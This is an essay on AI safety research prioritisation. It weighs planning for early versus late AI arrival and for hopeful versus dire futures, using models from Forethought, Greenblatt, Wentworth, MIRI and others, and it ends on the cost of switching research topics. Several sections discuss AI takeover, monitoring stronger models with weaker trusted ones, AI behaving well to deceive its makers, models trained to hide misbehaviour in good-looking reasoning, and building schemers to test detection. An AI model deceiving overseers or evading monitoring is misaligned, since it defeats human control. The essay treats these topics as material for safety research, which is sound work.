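Levin and Greenblatt rely mainly on neglectedness and predictability. Access to the leading AI companies is another reason to expect researchers to have more influence if AI comes early. Many AI safety researchers work at these companies or collaborate with them, so the companies are fairly likely to adopt a new safety technique. They may even listen to unusual concerns, such as whether AI systems have experiences that matter morally. MacAskill and Taylor expect this access to shrink if AI comes later. A government might take over the leading project, or China might take the lead, and even if neither happened, more people would be competing for attention.

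A forecast from 2020 partly tests the claim that the likely developers are predictable. In the discussion *What considerations influence whether I have more influence*, one participant assumed that somebody would build transformative AI within seven years, and gave a 40% chance that it would be OpenAI, 20% DeepMind and 40% anyone else. Another participant doubted that outsiders could know this, since a social media company or a trading firm might have more advanced systems in secret. Six years later, OpenAI and DeepMind are still among the leaders, but so is Anthropic, which didn't exist at the time. Even a few years ahead, it seems easier to predict the general picture than which companies will lead.

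### What late AI offers

If AI comes late, the people who worry about it will probably have more resources. The effective altruism community, which supplies much of the money and staff for AI safety, has historically grown by 10–25% a year, according to Forethought. At that rate, its resources would be 2 to 6 times as large in 2035 as in 2027, and 6 to 56 times as large in 2045. MacAskill and Taylor warn that the movement could fizzle out or drift from its values.

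Individuals would also have more influence if AI comes later. Delaney points out that many people in the field are still junior and would be more senior by then. He adds that anyone who thinks the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to support AI safety regulation has a reason to work on the assumption that AI will come later. Late AI also leaves time for the slow projects that Ord defends. One of Forethought's examples is backing candidates for state office, who need years to reach more powerful positions.

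When researchers choose a topic, they often also choose, without noticing, which AI arrival dates their work is suited to. According to Delaney, policy work inside AI companies can have an effect very soon, and work on American government policy is useful for almost any arrival date. Policy work in China or in medium-sized powers matters more if AI comes later.

The field's growth is a weaker reason to study late AI than it first appears, because helping the field grow may be a better way to use that growth than doing the research now. Ord made this point in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project. He thought an hour of early recruiting could well produce a hundred hours of work later. Research on a specific risk decades in advance could have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, because it might address the wrong problem or other people might have done it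 anyway with better tools. When he wrote, the median expert estimate for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, about 25 years away. Someone who expects AI in 2045 might therefore do best to spend the next few years training or recruiting, and leave most of the detailed research for later.

Neglectedness also doesn't have to fall steadily the later AI arrives. Kokotajlo's 2020 discussion includes the possibility that AI progress stalls for a long time, people stop thinking about safety, and those who warned about AI look like discredited doomsayers. Very late AI could then be as neglected as early AI. Another participant thought of time in terms of chaos, where a small action today can greatly change the distant future but nobody can calculate which action would change it in the right direction.

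On balance, Delaney finds the case for early AI a bit stronger, so he leans towards planning for the 30th percentile of one's timelines. That is early 2029 on Kokotajlo's forecast and probably around 2033 on Ord's. Delaney calls the rule very simplistic and says that in theory people should weigh the effects of their work at every date. Planning for a single date gives no way to compare a project that would have its effects in 2028 with one that would have them in 2040.

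### Two models from 2015

The earliest careful attempt to put numbers on the question is by Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*. He compared AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving 20 to 70 years away. When people have little idea how hard a problem is, he argued, their chance of solving it grows roughly with the logarithm of the work they do. One more unit of work is then worth less in proportion to the total that everyone will have done by the deadline. This gives:

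**value of early-AI work ÷ value of late-AI work = probability ratio × relevance ratio × (total late-AI work ÷ total early-AI work)**

The relevance ratio reflects how much better people can see what will be useful if AI comes soon. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from a handful of colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Their median estimates were that early AI was 0.22 times as likely as late AI, that present work on it was 1.5 times as relevant, and that late AI would receive ten times as much work in total. These multiply to 3.3, so by these estimates an extra unit of work would do about three times as much good on early AI, despite early AI being less likely.

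His second model assumes that work attracts more work, so someone who increases the total done so far by 1% also increases the total at every later date by 1%. A researcher's influence then depends on the size of the past total. His colleagues' median estimate was that people had done three times as much work on late AI as on early AI, so the ratio was 0.22 × 3, or 0.66. By this model, working on late AI was about 50% better.

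Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models. But the inputs varied so much that multiplying everyone's lowest estimates in the first model gives about 0.1, while multiplying the highest gives about 150. He noted that switching from one person's figures to another's could reverse the conclusion.

He used "soon" to mean before 2035, which covers two of Forethought's three futures. Few people who follow AI closely would now say that AI before 2035 is only a fifth as likely as AI in the following fifty years. Even Ord's median of 2038 suggests a ratio much nearer to 1. If the ratio is 1 and the other inputs stay the same, both models favour early AI, by factors of 15 and 3.

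But the other inputs have probably changed too. In a January 2026 comment under *Propose a debate topic*, Ord wrote that people trying to act altruistically on AI risk currently have a portfolio skewed towards the near term. Suppose they have now done three times as much work on early AI as on late AI. Under the second model, extra work on late AI is then three times as valuable as extra work on early AI, even if the two scenarios are equally likely.

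The first model also counts future work, much of which AI may do. *Which questions can't we punt?* argues that strategy researchers should concentrate on the early part of the transition to advanced AI, because AI will eventually increase the world's capacity for such research a hundredfold. The authors guess that this could happen in about five years. Any human study of a later problem would then add very little. A commenter replied that AI's help might not come in time. If there is a 50% chance that it doesn't, work done now on a later problem loses only about half its expected value. The commenter thought this loss wouldn't always change which topic someone should choose, because a person's best topic from one period, early or late, is fairly often more than twice as good for them as their best topic from the other.

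### Two ways to improve the future

Neither of Cotton-Barratt's models includes what happens after people solve the problem. MacAskill and Taylor make this the centre of their analysis for Forethought. They separate two ways of improving the long-term future:

- Preventing takeover: **fall in the probability of takeover × value of a future without takeover**
- Improving futures without takeover: **rise in their value × probability of avoiding takeover**

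The first formula affects the choice of date. Suppose a researcher could lower the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point whether AI came in 2027 or 2035. If the world would waste half its potential for other reasons in the 2027 scenario but none in the 2035 one, her work would do twice as much good if AI came in 2035.

MacAskill and Taylor therefore estimate how good the future would be at each date if AI didn't take over. They assume that almost all the expected value lies in a "near-best" future, and that humanity will get one only if it clears several hurdles. Each author guesses the chance of clearing each hurdle, given that the world has cleared the previous ones:

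| Chance of | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Having people with good enough values in power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
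| **Value, as printed** | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |
| **Value, multiplied out** | 0.210 | 0.275 | 0.157 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

Extreme concentration of power means that fewer than 20 people control nearly all the world's resources. Taylor estimates this risk from the chance that one country gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. For 2027, she gives China a 10% chance of gaining one, with a 50% risk of extreme concentration if it does. She gives the United States an 85% chance, with a 22% risk of a coup if it does. The total risk of extreme concentration is therefore about 24%, which leaves a 76% chance of avoiding it. She thinks an American coup becomes less likely by 2035, but a Chinese lead becomes more likely.

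The catastrophes in the second row are mainly wars and engineered pandemics. People have good enough values if careful reflection would lead them to the right ones. Reflection fails if, for example, they lock in their current values too soon or AI-made ideologies corrupt them. Bargaining fails if groups with different values can't make the trades that would give each most of what it wants. Both authors leave the chance of a near-best future once all these conditions are met at 1, because they have no strong opinion on how it varies with the date.

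### Checking the table

Taylor's figures for 2045 multiply to about 0.157, but the Forethought table lists 0.14. Using the table's figure, a future without takeover is 93% more valuable if AI comes in 2035 than if it comes in 2045, compared with 75% using the correct product. The error makes late AI look worse than Taylor's guesses imply, but it doesn't change the order of her three dates. MacAskill's 2045 value is also slightly off, though rounding could explain the difference.

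A larger weakness is that most of the result comes from the two most speculative rows, on values and reflection. If only the first two rows counted, the 2035 future would be 4% better than the 2027 one by Taylor's figures and 6% better by MacAskill's. Taylor calls her numbers for values and reflection "illegible guesses", and MacAskill says he feels particularly unsure about reflection.

MacAskill and Taylor attribute the lower value of 2027 mainly to the risk of concentrated power. Extreme concentration, as they strictly define it, accounts for only a small part of the gap, but milder concentration also affects the third row. If a hundred people held most of the power, that wouldn't count as extreme concentration, but it would still lower the chance that some of the people in power have good values.

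MacAskill and Taylor also give 2045 lower scores for different reasons. MacAskill's score drops most on values, because he thinks China is more likely to lead by then. Taylor's score drops most on reflection, because she is more worried about AI changing people's values if it comes late. They have different reasons, so their similar totals shouldn't count as agreement on the same argument.

### Direct workers and funders

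The thresholds come from dividing the printed values. For Taylor, 0.27 ÷ 0.21 is 1.29, so someone working to prevent takeover should focus on 2027 only if she can reduce the risk by at least 29% more then than in 2035. For MacAskill, 0.068 ÷ 0.044 is 1.54, a threshold of 54%. Without rounding, the thresholds are 31% and 56%. These figures assume that the two dates are equally likely. If a researcher thinks 2035 is twice as likely as 2027, she needs to achieve about 2.6 to 3.1 times as much in 2027 as in 2035 to justify focusing on 2027.

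Leaving probability aside, MacAskill and Taylor think that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately plausibly clear the threshold. Levin's multiplier of 3 for the years before 2029 would clear it too. If that multiplier measured only the reduction in takeover risk, adjusting for the value of the future would lower it to between 1.9 and 2.3, which still favours early AI.

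Funders have more trouble spending money well at short notice. A slower takeoff could also let them buy AI research labour, because there might be a long period in which AI systems can do human-level research and people can still control them. Once an AI system can do a particular job, a funder can pay for as many equally skilled copies as the budget allows, without recruiting or training anyone. Forethought therefore recommends that funders focus on dates closer to 2035.

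However, much of the safety community's wealth is in shares of leading AI companies, and one reason AI might come late is a slump that would cut the value of those shares. A funder who plans to spend in 2035 should therefore not assume the shares will keep their value, and might want to sell some of them earlier.

MacAskill and Taylor present this as a rough research note. They first thought the future would probably be more valuable if AI came later, because early AI looked so chaotic. They changed their minds partly because they hadn't fully appreciated how much more likely China was to lead at later dates. They say a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have made the early future look the most valuable. Early AI would then have no threshold to clear. They think their numbers are less important than the general point that the value of what one saves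 matters.

### Work on futures without takeover

For people trying to improve futures in which AI doesn't take over, the Forethought note tentatively recommends focusing on scenarios where AI arrives late, around 2045. The main reason is that their work is wasted if AI takes over, and takeover is probably less likely at later dates. There will have been more safety research by then, and takeoff will probably be slower. A slower takeoff helps because the most promising ways to prevent takeover use weaker, trusted models to monitor and train stronger ones, which works badly if the stronger models are too far ahead.

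MacAskill and Taylor take one counterargument especially seriously. Today's models learn first from human writing and so acquire a deep understanding of human values. AI built differently, for example by training it from scratch to win strategy games, might be much harder to align. If AI comes early, it will probably be built like today's models.

Even if late AI is safer, the advantage is limited. If the chance of avoiding takeover were 80% in 2027, certainty of avoiding it in 2045 would make this kind of work only 25% more valuable. If the 2027 chance were 50%, the value would double. A researcher who expects to lose much of her access to decision-makers by 2045 could easily lose more than she gains. MacAskill and Taylor say they don't know whether people will have better or worse opportunities to improve the future later, and they give no numbers for this part of the argument. So the advice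 to focus on late AI is weak unless the early risk of takeover is high.

### Five hundred people and two dates

An example from 2023 seems to show that the field should concentrate on early AI even if it gives early and late AI equal weight. A planner has 500 people and thinks AI is equally likely to arrive in 10 years or in 20. Nobody else will work on the problem. She wants the total work on each date to match its probability, so each date should get half of the work.

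To give the two dates equal total work, all 500 people must work on the earlier date for the first 10 years. If AI hasn't arrived by then, they will all spend the second decade on the later date. Assigning 250 people to each date at the start would therefore give the later date 7,500 person-years (2,500 from the first decade and 5,000 from the second) and the earlier date only 2,500. If the earlier date had more than a 50% chance, the planner couldn't give it a proportional share even by assigning everyone to it for the first decade.

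The arithmetic is right, but the planner has no reason to want proportional totals for their own sake. She wants the best expected outcome. With equal odds and equal influence, the two aims happen to coincide for any kind of diminishing returns, because the two dates are interchangeable. They come apart when the odds are uneven. Suppose the earlier date has a 30% chance. The best share of the first decade's work to spend on it is then:

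| | Logarithmic returns | Square-root returns |
|---|---|---|
| 500 people in both decades | 60% | 31% |
| The same, but each unit of early-AI work does twice as much good | 92% | 85% |
| The field grows to 2,000 people in the second decade | 100% | 78% |

Only the 60% in the first row gives proportional totals, with 3,000 person-years for the earlier date and 7,000 for the later one. With square-root returns, the planner should give the earlier date about half of that 3,000.

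The last row shows why expected growth can be a reason to work on early AI now. If many more people will be available in the second decade, work on late AI can be left to them. This assumes they will come whatever today's researchers do. If they come only because somebody spends the first decade recruiting and training them, as in Cotton-Barratt's second model, the planner needs to assign some of her 500 people to do that.

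The example also treats a person-year in the first decade as a perfect substitute for one in the second. This is false for work that has to happen in sequence. If a treaty needs 15 years of negotiation and institution-building, 500 people who start in year 11 will not finish it by year 20. A planner who wants such a treaty has to assign some people to it early. She can safely postpone only the work that a larger group could later do quickly.

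### Disagreements about facts and about goals

Evidence could in principle settle some of these disputes, such as whether late AI means a slow takeoff. MacAskill and Taylor expect that it does, but Kokotajlo expected the opposite in *What considerations influence whether I have more influence*. He thought that the longer AI took, the more computing power would be available, and the more likely it was that a new insight would set off a sudden advance. If he was right, much of the case for late AI fails, because institutions would have less warning, takeover would be more likely, and funders might not get a long period in which to hire AI researchers.

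Another disputed question is whether China would lead in AI. Kokotajlo thought that building AI would become more like building a dam, limited mainly by resources, so the lead would tend to move to Asia. A respondent thought new ideas mattered at least as much as resources, and that giant organisations and governments were bad at finding them. This dispute affects both access and the low value MacAskill gives to 2045.

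Other disagreements are about what to aim for. The thresholds of 29% and 54% matter only to people who also care how good the future is if there is no takeover. Someone who only wants to prevent takeover can multiply how much she can reduce the risk at each date by the probability that AI arrives then, and compare the results.

The row on values in the Forethought table mixes the two kinds of disagreement. How likely China is to lead is a factual question, but which values are good enough is not, or not in the same way. MacAskill gives some weight to the view that only people broadly sympathetic to utilitarianism, which judges actions by how much they increase total wellbeing, have good enough values. A reader who rejects that standard could accept all his forecasts and still fill in the row differently.

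MacAskill's low figures also affect which goal to choose. If the chance of avoiding takeover in 2027 is 80%, then by Taylor's estimate, raising it by 1 percentage point does as much good as raising the value of a future without takeover from 0.21 to about 0.2126. By MacAskill's estimate, it does only as much good as raising that value from 0.044 to about 0.0446. If improvements of a given size are equally hard to achieve in both cases, his figures favour improving the future over preventing takeover. He and Taylor recommend late dates for people who want to improve the future.

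Whether to focus on early or late AI can also depend on how likely catastrophe is overall. Delaney observes that if it is unlikely, much of the risk probably comes from AI arriving unusually early, so people trying to prevent catastrophe should prepare for that. If catastrophe is very likely, humanity may survive mostly in futures where AI arrives late, and work on those futures may have a better chance of success.

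## Whether to plan for hopeful or dire futures

Delaney's advice changes with the overall risk because work does little good in futures where catastrophe is almost certain to happen or almost certain to be avoided. The futures most worth studying lie in between. But researchers disagree about how bad the likely futures are, and some plan for a future they consider unlikely because it offers more hope or contains more of the danger.

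### The logistic model

Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) illustrates the idea with a city council vote. Lobbying may change the result if the members are undecided, but probably won't if they will all follow a mayor who has already taken a firm position. An outsider who doesn't know the mayor's position might put the odds at 50% in both cases.

The model behind this uses log-odds. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, P/(1 − P), and the log-odds are the logarithm of that number. The model assumes that a unit of work raises the log-odds by the same amount, α, whatever the starting point. The chance of success then follows an S-shaped logistic curve, which is steep in the middle and almost flat at both ends:

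**P = 1 / (1 + e^(−B − αE))**

Here B is the log-odds without any extra work and E is the amount of extra work. The slope of the curve gives the gain from one small unit of it:

**gain ≈ α × P(1 − P)**

If α is 0.1, each unit multiplies the odds of success by about 1.1. That adds 2.5 percentage points when the chance of success is 50%, 0.9 points when it is 10%, and 0.1 points when it is 1%. The curve is symmetrical, so a unit also adds 0.9 points at 90% and 0.1 at 99%.

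Differences in danger hardly matter when the chance of success, P, is moderate. P(1 − P) is 0.25 when P is 50% and still 0.21 when P is 30% or 70%. The differences matter much more when success is very unlikely or almost certain. A future with a 1% chance of success would have to be about 25 times as likely as one with a 50% chance to deserve the same attention.

Uncertainty about P lowers a researcher's expected gain. Someone who is certain that the chance of success is 50% expects 2.5 points from the push. Someone who thinks the chance is equally likely to be 10% or 90% has the same average but expects only 0.9 points. In general, the expected gain is α[m(1 − m) − v], where m is the average of P and v is its variance. Bates similarly argues in *Dissolving AI Risk* that the spread of risk estimates matters at least as much as the central estimate.

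This can make an unlikely future the best one to plan for. Suppose a researcher gives a 45% chance to futures where success is 1% likely, 45% to futures where it is 99% likely, and 10% to futures where it is 50% likely. About 74% of the expected benefit of a small push comes from the last group.

### When the curve misleads

The formula compares futures fairly only if α is the same in all of them. Forethought warns that α varies enormously between problems, and that successive units of work on the same problem may also shift the log-odds by different amounts. α may vary partly because of neglectedness, since an extra researcher may achieve more in a dire future where hardly anyone is working on safety. To match a future with a 50% chance of success, a future with a 10% chance needs an α 2.8 times as large, which is easy to imagine. A future with a 1% chance needs one 25 times as large.

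The curve itself may also be wrong. A commenter on *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* suggests assuming instead that each doubling of total effort removes a fixed percentage of the risk. Suppose a push removes 5% of whatever risk remains. The two models then agree at a 50% chance of success and diverge elsewhere:

| Chance of success before the push | Points added, logistic model | Points added, fixed cut in risk |
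|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 5.0 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 99% | 0.1 | 0.05 |

If work removes the same share of the risk in every future, the worst futures are always the best ones to work on. Whether this model or the logistic model fits better depends on why a future is dire. If twenty things must all go right and most of them probably won't, fixing one barely helps, as in the logistic model. If the danger comes mainly from a single mistake that nobody has noticed, finding it could remove a large share of the risk.

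### Greenblatt's plans A to E

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts futures by political will, or how hard governments and AI companies try to prevent a takeover by misaligned AI. What people should do depends a lot on this level of political will, so Greenblatt finds it helpful to plan for each level somewhat separately.

| Plan | Who makes the effort | Time available for safety work |
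|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
| B | The American government, which secures a lead | 1–3 years |
| C | The leading AI company, which uses up its lead | 2–9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company, with little support and limited computing power | Very little |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost none |

He put the risk of takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. His estimate for Plan D was about 45%, according to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 post by the head of the think tank CeSIA. The post describes Plan D as roughly today's world, with perhaps ten people in each company trying to put safety measures in place.

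In the logistic model, a push of the same size does 3.8 times as much good under Plan D as under Plan A, where success is already likely. Greenblatt concluded that people should mainly work on making Plans C and D go better, especially through the staff and leaders of AI companies. On these numbers, Plan E is also far more open to influence than Plan A, but hardly anyone in that scenario would carry out a technical plan, so the main task there is to create political will.

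In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Greenblatt said the safety community had focused too much on overly optimistic worlds, and that desperate ones deserve attention because much of the risk is there. But the level of risk in a future isn't a reliable guide to how much anyone can reduce it. Plan D has a good chance of success despite its high risk, but a future with a 99% risk does not.

The choice also depends on how likely each plan is. Greenblatt later helped the AI Futures Project write a scenario that compares a similar set of plans, all starting in early 2029. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, reports the range of odds that five of its authors, including Greenblatt, gave each plan, along with Eli Lifland's estimates of the chance of avoiding takeover. The last column multiplies the midpoint of the odds by P(1 − P):

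| Plan | Odds that it happens | Chance of avoiding takeover | P(1 − P) | Odds × P(1 − P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified international slowdown | 3–15% | 72% | 0.20 | 0.018 |
| B: sabotage of China's AI programme | 8–15% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.029 |
| C+: slowdown through domestic regulation | 8–25% | 45% | 0.25 | 0.041 |
| C: leading company uses some of its lead | 10–20% | 40% | 0.24 | 0.036 |
| D: race at nearly full speed | 25–50% | 25% | 0.19 | 0.070 |

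Influence differs so little between these plans that their scores depend almost entirely on how likely each plan is. Plan D scores nearly four times as high as Plan A (2.7 times if one also counts how good the future would be without a takeover). Plan D and the two versions of Plan C together make up about three quarters of the total score, which supports Greenblatt's advice.

Lifland says he is very much not confident in his precise estimates, and his co-author disagrees with him about Plan D. Greenblatt still puts the risk at about 45%, while Lifland puts it at 75%. The disagreement matters less here than it seems to, because P(1 − P) is 0.25 with Greenblatt's estimate and 0.19 with Lifland's.

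### Worlds where trial and error fails

Greenblatt's worse futures are dire mainly because too few people try to prevent the danger. A future can also be dire because people try but can't tell whether they are succeeding. Most engineers build something, see what goes wrong and fix it. John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) argues that if this method works for alignment, humanity will probably survive. The worlds where AI kills everyone are therefore mostly worlds where the method fails, so Wentworth wants researchers to focus on those.

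Wentworth mentions two familiar ways iterative design could fail. Takeoff could be so fast that the first design has to be right, or an AI system could behave well in order to deceive its makers. He thinks some simpler failures are harder to avoid. For example, an executive who pays programmers to reduce error messages will soon have software that fails silently. Wentworth expected training AI on human ratings to hide problems in the same way, because it rewards a system for mistakes that the raters overlook. Other problems take too long to appear. A brief laboratory test could not have revealed the harm from leaded petrol, for example.

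Something close to the silent-error problem has since occurred. People can catch misbehaviour in many AI models by reading the reasoning the models write out, unless training has taught them to make that reasoning look good. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* reports that Anthropic has acknowledged accidentally training models this way more than once. That supports Wentworth's worry about hidden problems, although Anthropic did notice these mistakes.

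Suppose, for illustration, that trial and error works in 70% of futures, where the chance of survival is 95%, and fails in the other 30%, where it is 20%. The futures where it fails then contain 87% of the risk. But under the logistic model, a push aimed at them does only 1.4 times as much expected good as one aimed at the futures where trial and error works. If the chance of survival where it fails were 5% instead of 20%, a push there would do less than half as much expected good as one aimed at the other futures.

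Researchers may also make less progress in those worlds, since most technical fields advance by trial and error. If they were half as productive without it, the advantage of 1.4 would disappear. A reader of Wentworth's essay made the related objection that trial and error rarely works perfectly or fails completely. People can often restate a problem to make at least part of it testable.

Deceptive AI is an example. Greenblatt has proposed building AI systems that scheme against their makers, using them to improve methods of detection, and then using those methods to build schemers that are harder to catch. Researchers could start with weak systems and hope that the lessons apply to stronger ones. Trial and error can't settle in advance whether they do, so Wentworth's argument still applies to that step. His argument gives researchers a reason to look for better tests as well as to do theory.

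In a remark quoted in the post on political will, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research says that five years ago he thought solving misalignment would take deep new insights. He now thinks that roughly 40 measures, none of which seem very hard, would probably remove much of the problem, but he expects companies to have the time or appetite for far fewer of them than he once expected. If he is right, the most important dire futures are ones where safety techniques exist but companies don't use them.

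### Playing to your outs

In card games, an out is a card that would still let a losing player win. The player should act as if it is coming, because she will lose whatever she does if it isn't. Delaney links this reasoning to the logistic curve, and applies it when he argues for studying late AI if catastrophe is very likely.

Forethought gives a milder version of this advice, which is that when a good outcome requires two things, someone working on one should act as if the other will probably turn out well. For example, a way to prevent an AI takeover that works best in futures where people would go on to build a good world can be a better choice than one that reduces the risk by more on average. This advice follows from multiplying the two chances, so it doesn't depend on the logistic curve.

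Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the non-profit MIRI, warns against making one convenient assumption after another. A researcher might assume that timelines are long because she could do nothing if they were short, then that governments will cooperate, and then that alignment is fairly easy. If each assumption independently has a 30% chance of being true, there is only a 2.7% chance that all three are, so she is preparing for a world that almost certainly won't exist.

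Another project might do equal good whether or not her assumptions hold. With one assumption at 30%, her project has to do more than 3.3 times as much good as the other when the assumption is true to be the better choice. With three such assumptions, it has to do more than 37 times as much when all of them are true. A rare opportunity might do 3.3 times as much good, but very few projects could do 37 times as much.

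Playing to one's outs, or planning only for the futures where success seems possible, makes sense only if the other futures are close to hopeless. Someone who gives those futures a 25% chance of success, as Lifland does for Plan D, can't justify ignoring them on these grounds. Each further assumption they plan around also needs its own argument that nothing useful can be done if it is false.

### Studying the future one wants

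A researcher can also study a future because she wants to bring it about. MIRI's technical governance team does this in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda of about 400 questions arranged around four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. It rates the risks of each:

| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt: countries build the means to stop dangerous AI development, then stop it | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
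| US National Project: the American government races to control AI worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch: companies continue with little regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage: countries slow AI by threatening one another's projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Lock-in means that the world gets stuck with harmful values or conditions, such as a permanent global dictatorship.

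The agenda concentrates on the first future because MIRI's team considers a halt the most credible way to avoid extinction. Its questions include how governments could use controls on specialised chips to enforce a long moratorium, and which computers they would need to monitor. It also covers the other three futures, partly to find ways out of them. One question is how an American national project could recognise that its strategy had become too dangerous.

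This focus makes sense on MIRI's assumptions. The team expects AI far beyond human ability to escape human control by default if companies build it soon. If the chance of success is 5% without a halt and 72% with one (Lifland's figure for Plan A), a small effort does about four times as much good with a halt as without one. Preparing for a halt is then the better choice if a halt is more than about 19% likely. With Lifland's estimates for the other plans, the threshold would be around 50%.

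MIRI's agenda doesn't depend entirely on a halt. MIRI distinguishes the ability to stop AI development, which it calls an Off Switch, from the decision to use it. Monitoring chips and evaluating dangerous systems would also help governments deal with terrorism and international instability.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes one desired future year by year. Its Plan A is a recommendation, not a prediction. In Plan A, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, who rewrote some sections, calls the plan a wish list in *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

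According to Hamamoto, the scenario depends on an American proposal in 2029, which China accepts. The two countries declare their computing power, inspect each other's data centres and pause training new models. Research restarts in 2030, almost all of it in public, and AI improves slowly until it matches the best human experts in 2035. Developers then stop making it more capable while researchers work on alignment, and cautiously resume in 2040. MIRI's halt, by contrast, could last for decades.

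A detailed story makes a plan easier to criticise. One reader of the announcement objected that Plan A needs political leaders to adopt the safety community's view of AI by 2028. The reader also thought the American government might take over the AI companies, a possibility the scenario leaves out. Yudkowsky's warning is about assumptions like these, and the authors' own odds of 3–15% already reflect how many things have to go right.

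Such low odds would be a strong reason not to prepare for Plan A if nobody could change them. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* criticizes Greenblatt's framework for treating political will as fixed when people could work to increase it. Greenblatt's 2026 figures put the risk of takeover at about 19% under a near-ideal Plan A and 45% under Plan D. Shifting one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A would therefore lower the overall risk by 0.26 points. If Plan D has a 37.5% chance, the midpoint of the authors' range, technical researchers would have to cut the risk under Plan D by about 0.7 points to achieve the same overall reduction.

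It is hard to say which would be easier. The post's author counts 40 members of the US Congress, about 7%, who have publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control. He also estimates that American AI governance has 3.6 researchers for every advocate. He therefore thinks advocacy is badly neglected, though he has an interest in that conclusion because his think tank does advocacy.

The AI Futures Project also plans for worse futures. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* explains that the technical plan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen wrote to accompany the scenario is meant for a responsible company in a Plan C world, which would have months rather than years to make its AI safe.

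## What it costs to change direction, and what carries over

A researcher who has prepared for one future can switch to another when forecasts change or when too many others are working on the first. If switching is easy, researchers can move to wherever the gaps are, and a student's first choice of topic matters little. If it is hard, researchers should mostly stay with what they already do well, and funders should look for newcomers to fill the gaps. Much of the disagreement between supporters of personal fit and supporters of a portfolio therefore depends on how hard it is to switch.

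### The pivot penalty

The main evidence comes from *The pivot penalty in research*, by Hill, Yin and colleagues (*Nature*, 2025). They studied millions of papers and patents, and measured how far each paper was from its authors' earlier work by comparing the journals it cited with those they had cited before. A score of 0 means the same mix of journals, and 1 means no overlap. They then checked how often papers became hits, defined as the 5% most cited in their field and year.

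Papers from 2020 that were closest to their authors' earlier work became hits 7.4% of the time, compared with 2.2% for those furthest from it. The penalty appeared in nearly every field and at every career stage, and it has grown over the past five decades.

That gap is large compared with the benefit of working on something neglected. In the earlier example of a field split 95 to 5, extra work on the neglected future was worth about 1.9 times as much. A researcher should stay where she is if switching would cut her useful output by a factor of 3.4, as it did the hit rate, but she should move if she would lose only a third of her output.

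The loss may also be temporary. Suppose she produces 30% of her usual output for two years after moving, and then recovers fully. If her work is worth 1.9 times as much on the new topic, she makes up the loss about three years after the move. Someone who moves to scenarios where AI arrives in 2040 has plenty of time for that, but someone who moves to scenarios where it arrives in 2028 may still be learning the subject when it does.

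People who change direction aren't a random sample, though. Some leave a topic because their work on it was going badly, and their next papers might have been weak anyway. Others leave because they spotted an unusually good opportunity, in which case the average researcher would lose even more by moving. To reduce this bias, Hill and colleagues looked at outside shocks such as the Covid pandemic, which gave many scientists a reason to move at the same time, and still found substantial penalties. Scientists could choose whether to respond to the pandemic, so some selection remains.

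Citations are also a poor measure of what a researcher achieves by switching to a neglected scenario, because few other people study it and could cite her. A good paper on governing AI in 2045 might help a government but be cited only six times.

Keeping the same research direction also has drawbacks when the field is changing, as AI research did when deep learning took over. AI safety may be more like AI research in those years than like a settled branch of chemistry.

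### What it takes to persuade a scientist

Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School, studied how much funders must pay to get scientists to change topics. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) sometimes invites applications for research on a specific topic, and scientists must decide whether the money is worth the change. According to the science advocacy group ACSH, Myers used NIH grant data from 2002 to 2009 and judged how close each scientist's work was to a topic by comparing the wording of the invitation with the scientist's published abstracts. His model also accounts for competition, since a scientist is less likely to apply if many strong rivals will.

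Myers estimated that getting a scientist to change topic by one standard deviation, which he considered a small change, took four times the usual funding, or an extra $1 million a year. This implies a usual grant of about $330,000 a year. The estimate is from his working paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). The published version, *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020), also concludes that the costs of switching are large.

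The extra million is the price of persuading a scientist to change direction, not a measure of lost research. She may be reluctant because she likes her topic, doubts she will win the grant or has a laboratory full of the wrong equipment. The money also pays for research. Myers found that the extra cost may be more than offset because more productive scientists pursue these targeted grants. A funder who pays generously for work on a neglected scenario might therefore attract better researchers while broadening the range of scenarios studied.

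Funders rarely pay researchers to change direction. Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, wrote that he knew of no grant meant simply to let scientists change their laboratory's focus. Funders almost always expect the money to produce papers. Myers worried that scientists might be stuck on topics that are easy to fund but less useful to society. For a funder who wants more people on late AI, six months' salary for reading and a trial project would cost far less than a permanent increase in grants.

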